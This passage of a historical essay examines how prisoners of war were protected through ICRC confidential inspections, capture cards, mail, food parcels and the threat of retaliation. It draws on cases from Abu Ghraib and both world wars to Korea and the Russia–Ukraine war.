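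The army also hid people from the ICRC. Major General Antonio Taguba, who investigated the prison's military police in early 2004, found that guards had moved six to eight prisoners around the building to keep them away from a visiting team. The army was holding these "ghost detainees" for other American agencies, such as the CIA, and had not registered them, so a full list of its registered detainees would not have exposed the deception. Other prisoners who had seen them might have told the delegates in private that men were missing, if they dared.

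The official investigation began because a soldier, Joseph Darby, gave the photographs to army investigators in January 2004. The following month the ICRC gave the coalition a confidential report on its 2003 visits, describing some of the methods as tantamount to torture. CBS broadcast the photographs at the end of April, and *The Wall Street Journal* published extracts from the leaked report in early May. Within weeks President Bush had apologised, Congress had held hearings and the first court-martial had convicted a guard.

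This sequence suggests that public exposure achieved what confidential reporting had not. It is weaker evidence that the ICRC should have published in November. In July 2003, Amnesty International publicly reported allegations of torture by coalition forces and caused no comparable outcry. The photographs were much harder to deny than a written allegation, and the leaked report appeared only after people had seen them. An ICRC statement would have carried more weight than Amnesty's because delegates had been inside the cells, but nobody can say whether it would have been enough.

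### The argument over confidentiality

The ICRC defends confidentiality mainly on the grounds that it gets delegates into places that would otherwise admit no one. A government that expects to read the findings in a newspaper has a reason to refuse the visit or to prepare the prison more carefully. A government may also discuss its failures more openly if the conversation will stay private. Delegates who are shut out can no longer register prisoners, check on those who have complained or notice when someone disappears. If the findings are published, the captor may also retaliate against the detainees who talked.

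Confidentiality also limits the use of the ICRC's findings in court. In 1999 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled that a former ICRC employee could not testify about what he had learned in his work, and the rules of the International Criminal Court give the organisation similar protection. Captors therefore have less reason to treat a delegate as a future witness, but a delegate can also do little to make an officer fear a later trial.

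Confidential reporting is hardest to defend when the captor's government already approves of the abuse. If senior officials have authorised harsh interrogation, they learn from a confidential report that their orders are being carried out. They can file it and still point to the ICRC's visits as evidence that they have nothing to hide. Critics add that the organisation tends to overvalue access because its staff can see the prisoners they are helping now, but not those whom an earlier warning might have protected.

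Critics of the ICRC's silence often cite October 1942, when its members decided against a public appeal about the treatment of civilians in the war. The draft did not name Germany or the Jews. An appeal so vague might not have saved anyone, and it might have endangered the ICRC's work for prisoners of war. But the ICRC had almost no access to the concentration camps for its silence to protect. Some of the French doctors who founded Médecins Sans Frontières in 1971 had worked for the Red Cross during the war in Biafra, Nigeria's breakaway region. They wanted an aid organisation whose staff would be freer to speak about what they saw.

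The ICRC can answer that other organisations already publicise abuses. Amnesty International and journalists can publish without losing access to prisons that would never have admitted them, while the ICRC works inside. This division of labour works only if those who publish can find out enough on their own. In a closed prison, the only outsiders with reliable information may be the ICRC delegates, who have agreed not to publish it.

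The case for confidentiality is therefore strongest when a captor's government wants to control its staff or has at least begun to respond, as at Camp Cropper. At Abu Ghraib, the delegates had seen the abuse themselves, heard an officer defend it and received an official reply that disputed the detainees' rights. By January 2004 there was a good argument that private talks about that prison had failed. The ICRC disagreed, and said after the leak that the Americans had been taking its concerns seriously. A fixed deadline, such as publication if abuse continues for three months, would make it harder for a captor to keep delegates talking indefinitely, but it would also give a government with something to hide a reason to refuse the first visit.

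## Letters, capture cards and food parcels

Months could pass between a delegate's visits, and he spoke to only a few prisoners each time. Between visits, the prisoners' own mail was often the only news of them to cross the front. Much of this mail went through the ICRC's offices in Geneva, as did much of the food that relatives and national Red Cross societies sent to the camps.

### A card from the camp

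In the Second World War, a prisoner who reached a camp could report his own capture by filling in a capture card with his name, rank, service number, state of health and new address. The camp posted the card to the ICRC's Central Prisoners of War Agency in Geneva, where staff indexed the details and passed the news to his home state and his family. He could also send a card directly to his family.

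The ICRC credits its delegate in Berlin with the capture card system. Until then, the agency had waited for official lists from the captor's government. With the cards, it could start work as soon as the post arrived. The captor still controlled the first step, because camp staff had to hand out the cards and send them off.

Many families knew only that a man was missing. During the First World War, the agency made one set of cards from the captors' lists and another from families' enquiries. The ICRC's *Reading the card and finding the reference number* shows that an enquiry card recorded the family's address, what they knew about the man's disappearance and what the agency had found out. When staff found cards for the same man in both sets, they could write to his family. If no list included him, his comrades might know more. In the Second World War, the agency used punched-card machines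 to identify prisoners from a missing man's regiment so it could ask them what they had seen.

A captor that has never reported a prisoner can claim that it never held him. That claim is hard to believe once the agency in Geneva has a card with his signature, a date and the name of a camp. If his letters stop, his family or the agency can ask for him by name. The captor must then produce him, say where it sent him or explain how he died, and outsiders can try to check any of these answers. The ICRC therefore regards registration as a first level of protection against ill-treatment and enforced disappearance. Registration could also help men in remote work detachments whom no delegate had met.

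Registration could not stop a captor that was determined to kill. The Gestapo shot the fifty airmen from Stalag Luft III although Germany had long acknowledged holding them. But Germany could not deny having held them, so it had to account for each man, and Britain could then test its explanation. A capture card did little for a prisoner moved to a place like Berga unless somebody quickly noticed and asked about him, and it did nothing for a soldier who died after surrendering but before reaching a camp.

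During the Spanish Civil War, neither side systematically reported its detainees to the ICRC. The ICRC opened a special service for Spain in October 1936, which collected names from delegates and unofficial sources and built an index of more than 120,000 prisoners. A man missing from the index might have been dead, free or held in a cell that nobody had reported.

### The size of the index

The ICRC's first agency, which opened in Basel in July 1870, forwarded 200 to 300 letters a day during the Franco-Prussian War. Its successor in the First World War received 15,000 to 30,000 letters a day, according to the ICRC's *The Tracing Archives*. In the Second World War the agency passed on about 120 million messages in six years, or about 55,000 a day.

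Sources differ on the number of index cards. The ICRC counts five million from the First World War, covering more than two million prisoners, but Swissinfo's *How the ICRC stood by First World War prisoners* (2014) gives seven million cards and 2.5 million prisoners. For the Second World War, one ICRC history gives about 25 million cards filled in by the agency over six years, while the ICRC's research guide gives nearly 36 million in the index in June 1947. The 1947 total includes six to seven million cards that concerned only civilians, which accounts for part of the difference. The two figures may also cover different dates or kinds of card.

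One man could have several cards, so these totals are not counts of prisoners. Captors in the First World War held between 6.6 and 9 million men, so the Geneva index covered well under half of them. The Danish Red Cross in Copenhagen did much of the tracing for the eastern front.

The work needed far more people than camp visits did. In April 1945 the ICRC employed 3,921 people, 2,585 of them working for the agency, and had about 30 delegates in all of Germany.

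### The rules on mail and relief

The early agencies had no treaty basis and relied on resolutions of Red Cross conferences and on the belligerents' cooperation. The Hague Regulations required each belligerent to open its own information bureau, but the 1929 convention was the first to provide for a central agency in a neutral country. The 1949 convention kept that agency and added more detailed rules.

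| Question | Hague Regulations of 1907 | 1929 convention | Third Geneva Convention of 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon may a prisoner report his capture? | No rule | Within a week of reaching a camp, by postcard to his family | Within a week of reaching a camp, by card to both his family and the central agency |
| How many letters may he send? | No rule | The captor sets the number | At least two letters and four cards a month, or fewer if the protecting power agrees that translators are too scarce |
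| How may censors treat his mail? | No rule | They must read it as quickly as possible | They must read it as quickly as possible, and each side may do so only once |
| Who hands out collective relief? | Relief societies, with the captor's permission | The prisoners' representative | The prisoners' representative, and the protecting power or the ICRC may supervise |
| May the captor provide less because relief arrives? | No rule | No rule | No |

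The last rule in the table addresses a captor's temptation to let food parcels replace rations. If a captor knows that a prisoner will receive several kilograms of tinned food each week, it can cut his ration without starving him. The captor then saves food because the other side is paying to feed its own men.

The treaties also exempted prisoners' mail and parcels from postage. But Germany, Italy and Vichy France argued that free carriage under the 1929 convention applied only to parcels with an individual prisoner's name on them, although most food travelled in bulk. They agreed to carry bulk shipments free on their railways after the ICRC raised the matter. The 1949 convention explicitly covers such shipments. It also allows the ICRC or the protecting power to run its own ships, trains and lorries if ordinary transport fails.

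Even with these rules, a letter reaches a prisoner only if the captor delivers it. In October 2026 the ICRC invited families of confirmed prisoners of war to write to them, and said it would hand the letters to the detaining authorities (*Ukraine*, 2026).

### What censors removed

Censors on both sides read prisoners' mail. They looked mainly for military information, such as the location of a factory or the effects of an air raid, but a captor could also use censorship to hide abuse. Captors had some reason to be strict, because British officers in German camps sent intelligence home in coded letters that looked harmless.

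The Prisoner of War, the British Red Cross journal for relatives, gives some idea of what got past the censors. In August 1944 a chaplain at a work detachment of Stalag IV C wrote a letter describing the place "as far as the censorship allows". He reported that the detachment had grown from 1,200 to about 1,800 British troops, that the men were fit and that they had enough food parcels to last until Christmas. The journal had reason to choose cheerful letters, so its selection is a poor sample. But the February 1945 issue that printed his letter opened with an article for readers distressed by letters about hunger in the camps. German censors were evidently letting many such complaints through. They may have cared less about hunger, which Germany could blame on bombed railways, than about reports of beatings or shootings.

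Letters could also supplement inspection reports, but relatives had little help in judging the many accounts they received. In December 1944 the journal printed a visitors' report that officers at Oflag IV C, the camp at Colditz, could shower only once every ten days. A father then wrote in to say that his son was taking cold baths most of the day, and the editor concluded that conditions had improved. But the son had also mentioned a very hot week, so he was probably writing in summer, perhaps before the visitors came.

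Slow delivery made this worse. On 25 January 1945, the latest English mail at a prisoners' hospital near Nuremberg dated from the first week of December, about seven weeks earlier. According to *WW2 American Prisoner of War Relief Packages*, German aircraft had carried prisoners' airmail from Lisbon every day until the Allies liberated France and practically cut the route.

The home state could also suppress news. After the surrender at Stalingrad in February 1943, 91,000 German soldiers entered Soviet captivity. The Soviets allowed some of them to write home, but the German authorities had claimed that the Soviets took no prisoners, and they routinely intercepted the letters to keep families from learning that the men were alive. In April 1943 the wife of General Walter Heitz nevertheless received a letter from him, and she went on to correspond with hundreds of anxious relatives.

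### How families used the letters in the First World War

News from a camp had little effect unless somebody acted on it. *Hidden presences* (Wylie, 2025) traces how prisoners' relatives became a political force between 1914 and 1918 and then lost much of their influence.

Many officers and officials still regarded surrender as a disgrace, and Britain's war minister warned in 1918 against treating prisoners "almost as heroes". Local relief work, which began with parcels, made sympathy for prisoners respectable. In Ireland, Lady MacDonnell's association was sending up to 2,700 parcels a fortnight by mid-1916, and her husband drew on what he learned from this work when he spoke in the House of Lords. French families spent an estimated 7.4 million francs on parcels.

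Relatives also passed letters to newspapers and members of parliament. Wylie links their complaints to the start of neutral inspection. In November 1914 the American ambassador in London, exasperated by "almost hopeless tangles and lies" about prisoners in the British press, sent one of his staff to look at camps in Germany and Austria-Hungary. The ICRC began its own visits after a flood of appeals from relatives. Letters therefore helped create the demand for inspectors, who could then check the letters' claims.

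Relatives were most clearly successful in getting prisoners released. In 1915 Britain refused to negotiate directly with Germany and was slower than France to exchange badly wounded prisoners. In February 1916 the Foreign Office minister Lord Robert Cecil argued that public feeling about prisoners mattered militarily because it affected the morale of the army and the nation. British policy softened that spring. In July 1917 Britain and Germany agreed at The Hague that "barbed wire disease", the mental effects of long captivity, could qualify a prisoner for transfer to a neutral country.

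Pressure on one government could also affect its allies. In April 1918, under pressure from prisoners' families, France agreed with Germany to send home fathers of large families and men who had spent more than 18 months in captivity. British officials had earlier complained of French "sentimental rubbish". But they knew that the British public would not accept worse terms for its own men, so they resumed negotiations. Relatives of more than a hundred British officers and men held by the Ottomans also petitioned parliament for the advantages that prisoners in Germany had won.

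Family pressure only partly explains these agreements, because Germany wanted its own men back too. But Paul Dinichert, a Swiss official who had hosted the wartime talks, thought governments had acted less out of humanity than to satisfy relatives at home. Wylie argues that the 1929 convention reflected this view. Dinichert presided over the conference, and the convention protected prisoners' mail and private parcels and encouraged belligerents to make further agreements. Wylie's argument is plausible, but the minutes do not show that anyone made Dinichert's point to the delegates. The same provisions could have come from wartime practice.

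### The uncensored letters

Relatives could put pressure only on their own government. Germany used this in 1916 and 1917 by letting French prisoners in its reprisal camps send uncensored letters home. Their families then pressured the French government into giving way over the German prisoners in North Africa.

In the earlier model of deterrence, a captor suffers when its abuse becomes known. Here Germany wanted the abuse known and used accurate letters to publicize it. French families could read about their own men's suffering, but they had no comparable letters from the Germans in Morocco and could not easily judge whether Germany's complaint was fair. A family with a man in a reprisal camp would have had good reason to want a concession whether or not the complaint was fair.

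Mail could also encourage retaliation in other ways. When deliveries were interrupted, relatives often called for measures against enemy prisoners. Letters made governments care more about their captured men. This made them more wary of provoking retaliation, but it also gave their enemy more to gain by mistreating the men it held.

### Why families lost influence after 1941

British relatives founded the Prisoners of War Relatives Association in London in May 1940, and by 1943 it was coordinating more than 180 local groups. Its greatest opportunity came when the British Red Cross failed to supply the camps properly after the defeats of the summer of 1940. Winifred Coombe Tennant, whose son was an officer in a German camp, sent members of parliament detailed memoranda. By November, members were raising the subject in the House of Commons at least twice a week. Mrs Ian Campbell organised parcels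 from Lisbon for her husband's camp in Bavaria when neither the government nor the Red Cross seemed able to do as much.

Parcels were reaching the camps in satisfactory numbers by early 1941. In June a War Office minister, Richard Law, warned colleagues that another breakdown would bring "a still greater and more bitter agitation" from relatives. Wylie calls the parcel crisis the high point of the relatives' influence in Britain. The government could solve the problem without Germany's consent or much disturbance to the war effort.

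Relatives could do much less when the enemy had to agree. In October 1941 an exchange of badly wounded prisoners across the Channel collapsed at the last moment. According to Wylie, Hitler believed that public opinion could force Churchill to agree, so he demanded too much. Many of the wounded died before the first exchange two years later. The apparent influence of British families may have harmed the prisoners by encouraging Hitler to bargain harder.

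Families elsewhere had less freedom to campaign. Vichy France built its propaganda around the prisoners and absorbed their wives' associations into it. In Germany, relatives of soldiers missing in the east could exchange bits of news but could not challenge government policy. In November 1944 the German high command made families personally liable for men who deserted. British relatives of prisoners in the Far East could win only small improvements against Japan's restrictions.

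Wylie concludes that families could help prisoners only while governments still accepted some humanitarian limits on the war. He adds that the drafters of the 1949 convention had learned not to rely on relatives, and so strengthened neutral inspection. But a captor that did not care about enemy families was unlikely to welcome neutral visitors either, and inspection had failed in many of the places where families could not help, including the eastern front and much of the Far East.

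### From the packing table to the camp

The American Red Cross aimed to give each American prisoner one food parcel a week. About 13,500 volunteers packed the boxes in New York, Philadelphia, Chicago and St Louis. *WW2 American Prisoner of War Relief Packages* puts the total at more than 27 million parcels, for American and other Allied prisoners. The British Red Cross sent over 20 million standard food parcels, and the Canadian Red Cross about 16.5 million.

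Neutral ships took the American parcels to Lisbon or Marseilles, and trains carried them to Geneva. The ICRC stored them there and sent them to the camps by rail. Parcels for the Far East travelled on ships exchanging diplomats, or on Soviet vessels to Vladivostok, but Japan's restrictions kept most of its prisoners from receiving them regularly.

At the camp, the prisoners' representative checked the delivery, signed a receipt for Geneva and organised the distribution. This worked well at a transit camp for airmen that ICRC delegates visited in January 1945. The prisoners controlled a storeroom with 4,000 standard parcels and 600 for invalids, and the Germans helped to transport parcels to neighbouring camps. Elsewhere, guards sometimes stole from the boxes. The representatives also had to make decisions about transport. At Stalag III A, deliveries for two small camps nearby went to the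 main camp first, because losses were more likely when a load did not fill a railway truck.

Relatives could add a few things. British guidance, *Communication with Prisoners of War Interned Abroad*, let them have their chemist send medicine for a particular prisoner directly to the Red Cross, up to a pound and a half for each person. British intelligence hid escape equipment in parcels from invented charities but kept it out of Red Cross parcels so that Germany would have no reason to stop the food parcels.

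A Canadian parcel held about four kilograms of food, including butter, milk powder, tinned meat and fish, biscuits, jam, dried fruit, sugar and chocolate. Based on ordinary calorie values for these foods, it probably gave one man roughly 2,000 kilocalories a day for a week. The German rations at Stalag III A in February 1945 come to about 1,800 a day by a similar calculation. A prisoner with both would have had about 3,800 a day, enough for heavy work. On the German ration alone, he would have lost weight even if he did very little.

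### When transport failed

By May 1944 the British had built up about two million parcels in Geneva, and 160,000 a week were leaving for the camps. Deliveries to Geneva then stopped. Two of the supply ships had accidents, the Lisbon–Marseilles service ended after 16 May, and the Allies invaded southern France in August. Hansard (1944) records that in November a member of parliament asked about 1.5 million parcels waiting at Lisbon, more than nine weeks' supply at the May rate.

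At 160,000 parcels a week, the stock in Geneva could last until about mid-August. In September the Red Cross halved the issue to one parcel a fortnight, just before winter. The German high command then made the shortage worse by forbidding camps to keep food reserves. Prisoners in some camps had to eat two or more parcels each in one week and afterwards had none left. Germany may have feared that prisoners would use the tins to escape, but the order removed the reserves they needed in case the railways failed.

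The route from Marseilles to Geneva had reopened by December, according to The Prisoner of War. In February 1945 the journal told relatives that only a shortage of rail transport through Germany now prevented a full weekly issue of parcels, and that there were reasons for hope. That month, the representative of the 1,700 long-standing British prisoners at Stalag III A had 22 standard parcels left, because he had shared his reserves with men arriving from the east. Those men had left tens of thousands of parcels behind in their old camps for lack of transport.

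The ICRC also found it harder to confirm deliveries. It sent three wagons carrying 6,500 food parcels from Switzerland to Stalag IV G on 22 February and 7 March. When the ICRC wrote about them in the spring, it still did not know whether they had arrived. It had also sent ten lorries of medical supplies for prisoners of every nationality there.

Allied bombing had wrecked the railways that carried the food, so this shortage was not due to German ill will alone. The head of the British prisoners' department admitted in the journal that the resulting lack of trains was helping to shorten the war.

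### Food and information

Food parcels improved prisoners' diets whether or not anyone in Geneva learned that they had arrived. The receipts gave outsiders information, and might restrain the captor by showing that someone outside was keeping count. These two effects are easy to confuse because they usually occurred together.

Receipts also helped show why prisoners were hungry. If a receipt confirmed that a wagon had arrived and the men were still starving, the captor had probably cut their rations or taken the food. If Geneva had sent a wagon and no receipt came back, the cause might be a bombed railway or a theft. If nothing had left Geneva, the problem was earlier in the supply chain, perhaps in the Allies' own shipping. Nobody could tell from a hungry prisoner's letter which of these had happened, so receipts could keep a government from blaming the enemy for a shortage the enemy had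 not caused. They also reassured the Allies that food they let through their blockade was reaching prisoners rather than German troops.

How much a receipt proved depended on who signed it. A representative's receipt for a wagon showed that he was alive and that the goods had reached him, but not that every prisoner had eaten his share. A receipt signed by the prisoner himself was better evidence about him. Such receipts mattered most for civilians in the concentration camps, since the ICRC had no full lists of them and its delegates could not follow the parcels inside. Its archive still holds acknowledgements from people who received packages there, according to Oorlogsbronnen's *Selected records from the International Committee of the Red Cross*. Some recipients added the names of fellow inmates, so the ICRC could address parcels to them too. But a dated signature showed only that someone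 had been alive that day, and the SS could forge or extort one.

In early 1945 delegates were still visiting Stalag III A and other camps and reporting on rations, so outsiders knew that the men were hungry, but few parcels were arriving. This knowledge did not by itself raise German rations. The commandant of Stalag III A had no more food to give, and at Stalag XIII C the Germans had recently cut the ration. With the economy collapsing, prisoners needed lorries and food more than further visits.

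### The prisoners of Caporetto

The fate of the Italians captured at Caporetto suggests how much parcels mattered. In October and November 1917, German and Austro-Hungarian troops broke through the Italian front and took about 270,000 prisoners. The Italian government doubted its soldiers' loyalty and refused to send them relief parcels. Wylie and Cameron put the death rate among these prisoners at upwards of 14 per cent, which would mean at least 38,000 deaths. Wylie has no doubt that the refusal contributed to the high death rate among Italians in Austro-Hungarian captivity.

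French and British prisoners of the Central Powers received far more food from home. According to official German postwar figures, around 3 per cent of those held in Germany died, though historians suspect that this is too low. If that figure is right, the gap between them and the Italian prisoners is about 11 percentage points, or some 30,000 men in a group the size of the Caporetto prisoners. These deaths cannot all be attributed to the lack of parcels, because the two groups differed in several other ways.

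The Italians spent their whole captivity in the last year of the war, when food was scarcest, whereas the figures for the French and British also cover better years. Many of the Italians were held in Austria-Hungary, which was less able than Germany to feed its own people. They had arrived exhausted after a chaotic retreat, and in 1918 influenza spread among already weak prisoners. Their captors may also have treated them more harshly than other prisoners because Italy had been an ally of both Germany and Austria-Hungary before the war.

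Comparing Italian prisoners with one another would avoid some of these problems. Officers were usually more likely to survive than their men, and more of them had families who could afford private parcels. But officers also received pay and did not have to work, so the difference in survival cannot be attributed to food alone. The fairest test would compare enlisted men who did the same work in the same camp, some with private parcels and some without.

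The captors could also see from Rome's decision that it was unlikely to retaliate on behalf of captured soldiers it would not feed. Fewer parcels also meant fewer receipts, so outsiders had less evidence of who was still alive. Some of the deaths may therefore reflect the captors' belief that Rome would not punish neglect. But hunger is the simpler explanation for most of the difference, because men who depended on a starving captor's rations could die even if the captor wished them no harm.

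Germany, like Italy, punished its own men in this way. In late November 1944 the German army's administrative office began to wind down parcel deliveries to German prisoners in France, on the grounds that most of them had surrendered too easily. The office conceded that brave soldiers would also suffer, which it called "unfortunate".

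## Cases that separate observation from retaliation

British and American prisoners in Germany were visited by neutral delegates, and their home countries also held German prisoners, so their treatment alone cannot show whether the visits or the threat of retaliation protected them. Other captors faced only one of these pressures, or neither. The table groups the main cases by whether neutral delegates visited the prisoners and whether the enemy could retaliate against the captor's own captured men.

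| | The enemy could retaliate | The enemy could do little or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral delegates visited | British and American prisoners in Germany, 1939–45; Russian prisoners in Ukraine since 2022 | German prisoners in France, 1945–48; North Korean and Chinese prisoners of the UN Command, 1950–53 |
| Few or no neutral delegates visited | Prisoners on both sides of the eastern front, 1941–45; Ukrainian prisoners in Russia since 2024 | Germans to whom the western Allies denied prisoner-of-war status in 1945 |

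Some of these cases do not cleanly separate observation from retaliation. North Korea and China held UN prisoners throughout the Korean War, so they could have retaliated, but they already treated those men so badly that a further threat had little effect. The captors also differed in wealth, ideology and war aims. A country short of food may feed its prisoners badly even when observers visit, and a government that despises a people may kill captured soldiers despite the risk to its own.

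### Germans who surrendered in 1945

Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed both pressures on the western Allies almost at once. Their own captured soldiers were free, so nobody could retaliate against them. Switzerland stopped acting for Germany because there was no longer a German government to represent.

The Allies had also prepared a way around the 1929 convention. The American army classed many Germans who surrendered at the end of the war as "disarmed enemy forces", and the British called theirs "surrendered enemy personnel". Neither government regarded them as prisoners of war. Wylie and Crossland note that the western powers resisted the ICRC's efforts to help these men, and that its outspoken criticism of the policy harmed its standing with those governments.

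Food was the main practical reason for the new labels. The convention entitled prisoners to the same rations as the captor's own troops at base camps, and Allied planners did not believe they could supply those rations to millions of men in a ruined country. In the spring and summer of 1945, the American army held hundreds of thousands of Germans in open fields along the Rhine, where many slept in holes they had dug. A West German government commission later counted roughly 3,000 to 4,500 deaths in the six worst camps, which had held about 557,000 men. Some historians put the total for all the Rhine camps closer to 10,000.

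James Bacque, a Canadian novelist, claimed in 1989 that between 800,000 and a million Germans had died in American and French camps. Specialists have rejected this figure, most fully in a volume edited by Günter Bischof and Stephen Ambrose. Bacque treated the "other losses" column in American army returns as a count of deaths, but it mostly recorded men the army had released or transferred. Even without his figure, the bad conditions in the camps need an explanation.

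The armies that ran these camps had kept most of their earlier German prisoners in decent conditions, and neither their governments nor their beliefs had changed much in a few weeks, so regime or ideology can't easily explain the fall in standards. But the number of prisoners had risen enormously, food was scarce across Europe, and Allied soldiers had just seen the concentration camps.

Germans already held in the United States make a better comparison, because their numbers had not suddenly grown and the country was well fed. The army cut their rations in the spring of 1945, as the last American prisoners in Germany were coming home. ICRC delegates could still visit these camps, so the timing suggests that fear of retaliation had helped restrain the army. The evidence is still mixed, because officials cited food shortages, the public was furious about the concentration camps, and the Swiss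 had stopped visiting on Germany's behalf.

Britain also used the label "surrendered enemy personnel" for Japanese troops in Asia, and kept some of them as labourers until 1947. A captor could apparently relabel its captives once the enemy had collapsed, even if it could feed them.

### German prisoners in French hands

France also held Germans after Germany's defeat, but it called them prisoners of war and let the ICRC visit. It wanted their labour to rebuild the country. Fabien Théofilakis, who has written the fullest archival history of these men, puts their number at close to a million between 1944 and 1948. The American army had captured more than 700,000 of them and handed them over to France.

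France could barely feed its own people, and many of the prisoners arrived weak. In the late summer of 1945 Jean-Pierre Pradervand, head of the ICRC's delegation in France, warned that about 200,000 of them were so undernourished that they might not survive the winter. He reportedly got little satisfaction from the French government and took his findings to American headquarters in Frankfurt. That autumn the American army sent supplies, took back some of the weakest men, and suspended transfers to France until 1946.

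Germany could not retaliate, so the ICRC's warning must have worked through someone else. The American army could withhold the prisoners France wanted as workers, and it had its own reason to act, because the starving men had been its prisoners and people could blame it for handing them over. French newspapers were also reporting on the camps, so the ICRC was not the only source of pressure. Still, among these cases, this is the best example of an observer without force getting help for prisoners whose own country could not protect them.

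Article 12 of the 1949 convention gave such cases a legal basis. It requires a state that transfers prisoners to an ally to correct serious failures in their treatment or ask for them back. China entered a reservation on a related point when it ratified the convention in 1956. According to Wylie and Crossland, China held that the original captor stayed responsible after a transfer within a coalition.

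The suspension gave France a reason to improve conditions, but it is hard to say how many lives it saved. The official count of German deaths in French captivity is about 24,000, or between 2 and 3 per cent of the prisoners, and some historians think it too low. American supplies and better harvests would have reduced deaths even if France had felt no pressure. France also needed fit workers, which gave it a motive to keep the men alive.

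Observers achieved less in France, which badly wanted the prisoners' labor. France put close to 50,000 German prisoners to work clearing mines while ICRC delegates were visiting its camps, although the 1929 convention banned dangerous work. By the official count, about 1,800 of them died. The United States pressed France to send home the men it had handed over, yet the last prisoners did not leave until the end of 1948, more than three and a half years after the war in Europe ended.

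France also shows that a captor can admit visitors while treating its prisoners badly. It let delegates in while men were starving, and it did not shut them out after they complained to its ally. One plausible reason is that France depended on American supplies and, having just had 1.8 million of its own men in German hands, wanted to be seen as keeping the Geneva rules.

### The United Nations Command in Korea

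The Korean War offers a longer test, because the UN Command, the American-led force fighting for South Korea, let ICRC delegates visit its camps, while North Korea and China did not. The ICRC sent North Korea 200 messages between June 1950 and December 1951 and received replies to only two. Its president travelled to Peking in the spring of 1951 but achieved nothing lasting. China said that its troops in Korea were volunteers for whom it had no responsibility.

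The UN Command kept its camps open to the ICRC without getting the same access in return. It often complained about having to apply the convention alone, but Wylie and Crossland find that the ICRC's failure in the north did not materially affect its work in the south. They argue that the command had little choice, because excluding the ICRC would have damaged the command's international standing, lent support to communist claims that it was using germ warfare, and ended any chance of getting aid to its own men in enemy camps.

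The command's concern for its standing and its fear of the germ warfare claims both involved outside audiences. It also wanted to get aid to its own men, which shows that reciprocity still played some part, though the command was hoping for better treatment of those men rather than fearing worse.

The command then tried to limit what the delegates could find. General Douglas MacArthur had announced in August 1950 that his forces would be guided by all four Geneva Conventions. He later confined this to the convention on prisoners of war and left South Korea responsible for civilians, whom its troops were treating appallingly. According to an American memorandum that Wylie and Crossland quote, the command would not recognise the ICRC's role under all four conventions "because of what its delegates might discover and report".

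This memorandum is valuable evidence about motives. The command would not have needed to restrict the reports unless it expected them to have consequences, and the restrictions suggest that it may have had something to hide. The memorandum also shows that a captor can respond to observation by limiting what observers can examine. The civilians whom the delegates could not ask about were probably in more danger than many of the prisoners they could visit.

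The command came to value the delegates' experience and sometimes asked them for help outside their usual duties. The delegates arranged legal counsel for prisoners in cases where the camp authorities had allegedly abused their power. No foreign government was in a position to do this.

The delegates' presence did not keep the camps peaceful. On Koje-do, an island off Korea's south coast, communist and anti-communist prisoners fought for control of the compounds and killed one another. Delegates toured the compounds by day and could do little about the courts that prisoners held at night. In February 1952 American troops killed more than seventy prisoners in a single clash, and the command later used tanks and tear gas to restore order.

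American wealth explains some of the difference between the two sides, since the UN Command could feed its prisoners and North Korea often could not. War aims also mattered, because the western governments wanted prisoners to be free to refuse repatriation, and each man who refused embarrassed the communist side. This gave the western governments a reason to treat prisoners decently, but also to overlook pressure on men who wanted to go home.

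Wylie and Crossland conclude that reciprocity had little appreciable effect in Korea, and think the same of most later wars. The evidence supports them on one point, that good treatment of prisoners in the south did not lead to good treatment in the north. For example, Peking was not swayed when the ICRC passed on the names of communist prisoners. But the war hardly tested the threat of retaliation, because the UN Command never seriously threatened to starve or kill its prisoners if the enemy kept mistreating UN soldiers.

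Conditions in the northern camps improved even though no neutral delegate had entered them. Most of the Americans who died in captivity died in the first winter, and deaths fell sharply after the summer of 1951, when armistice talks opened and China took over much of the camps' administration. Better supplies and milder weather would have helped, but live prisoners had also become more useful for bargaining and propaganda. China and North Korea evidently cared about opinion abroad, but they chose the witnesses themselves, letting sympathetic foreign visitors tour the camps and putting "re-educated" prisoners on the radio.

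### Retaliation without an observer on the eastern front

Germany and the Soviet Union fought for nearly four years, and each held many of the other's soldiers, with no neutral observers in the camps. Germany captured about 5.7 million Soviet soldiers, of whom some 3.3 million died. Estimates of German deaths in Soviet captivity range from about 360,000, in Soviet records, to around a million. If the ability to retaliate were enough to protect prisoners, far fewer should have died.

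The dates weaken that conclusion. About two million of the Soviet prisoners had died by February 1942, when the Soviet Union held very few Germans and Hitler's government had until recently expected to win within months. Germany therefore had little to fear from retaliation when it did the most killing. Its treatment of Soviet prisoners improved somewhat later, as the Soviet Union captured more Germans, but by then Germany also needed labour. Neither government seems to have placed much value on saving its own captured soldiers. Stalin had disowned those who surrendered, and the Nazi leadership was prepared to let families believe that the men captured at Stalingrad were dead.

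Ideology is the simplest explanation for Germany's treatment of Soviet prisoners. The regime had planned to feed its army from Soviet territory, accepting mass starvation as a result, and it regarded Slavs as inferior and believed commissars should be shot. Deaths among German prisoners in Soviet camps had more to do with hunger, typhus and the men's condition on arrival than with ideology. The Swedish protection that Moscow failed to obtain might therefore have eased conditions in the Soviet camps, but it could hardly have changed Germany's policy of deliberate starvation in 1941.

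Charles de Gaulle's memoirs describe a rare case of a threat that seems to have worked with no neutral involved. In June 1942 Free French troops held Bir Hakeim, in Libya, against German and Italian attack. Berlin radio announced that Germany would execute the Frenchmen captured there because they did not belong to a regular army. De Gaulle replied on the BBC that he would then have to do the same to the Germans his forces held. By his account, Berlin radio announced the same evening that Germany would treat the French prisoners as soldiers, and it did.

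The Free French had no protecting power that Germany recognised, so observation cannot explain the reversal. But de Gaulle had an interest in crediting his threat, and Rommel's army in Africa generally treated captured soldiers correctly whatever Berlin announced. The threat was also public and immediate, and it concerned a single act that Germany itself had broadcast, so nobody needed a delegate to find out what had happened. Abuse inside a camp is harder to see, and without a delegate, a government that wanted to respond would have had to guess what had happened.

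### Russia and Ukraine since 2022

Russia and Ukraine can each retaliate, but only Ukraine now admits neutral visitors. In February 2026, Russia held more than 4,000 Ukrainian military personnel and Ukraine held about 4,000 Russian prisoners of war, according to Ukrainian figures in The Kyiv Independent (2026).

Early in the war, the ICRC had some access to prisoners on both sides. Swissinfo's *Red Cross visits more POWs held by Russia and Ukraine* describes visits in late 2022, after months in which the ICRC had reached hundreds of them but called its access "sporadic". An ICRC spokeswoman confirmed in The Straits Times' *Red Cross says no access to prisoners of war in Russia* (2026) that its last visit in Russia was in 2024. Between the invasion and the end of August 2026, the ICRC visited more than 9,800 prisoners of war, mainly in Ukraine. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, went to Russia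 on 1–2 July 2026 to discuss access and other subjects, according to the ICRC's *Russia* (2026), but visits there had not resumed by the autumn.

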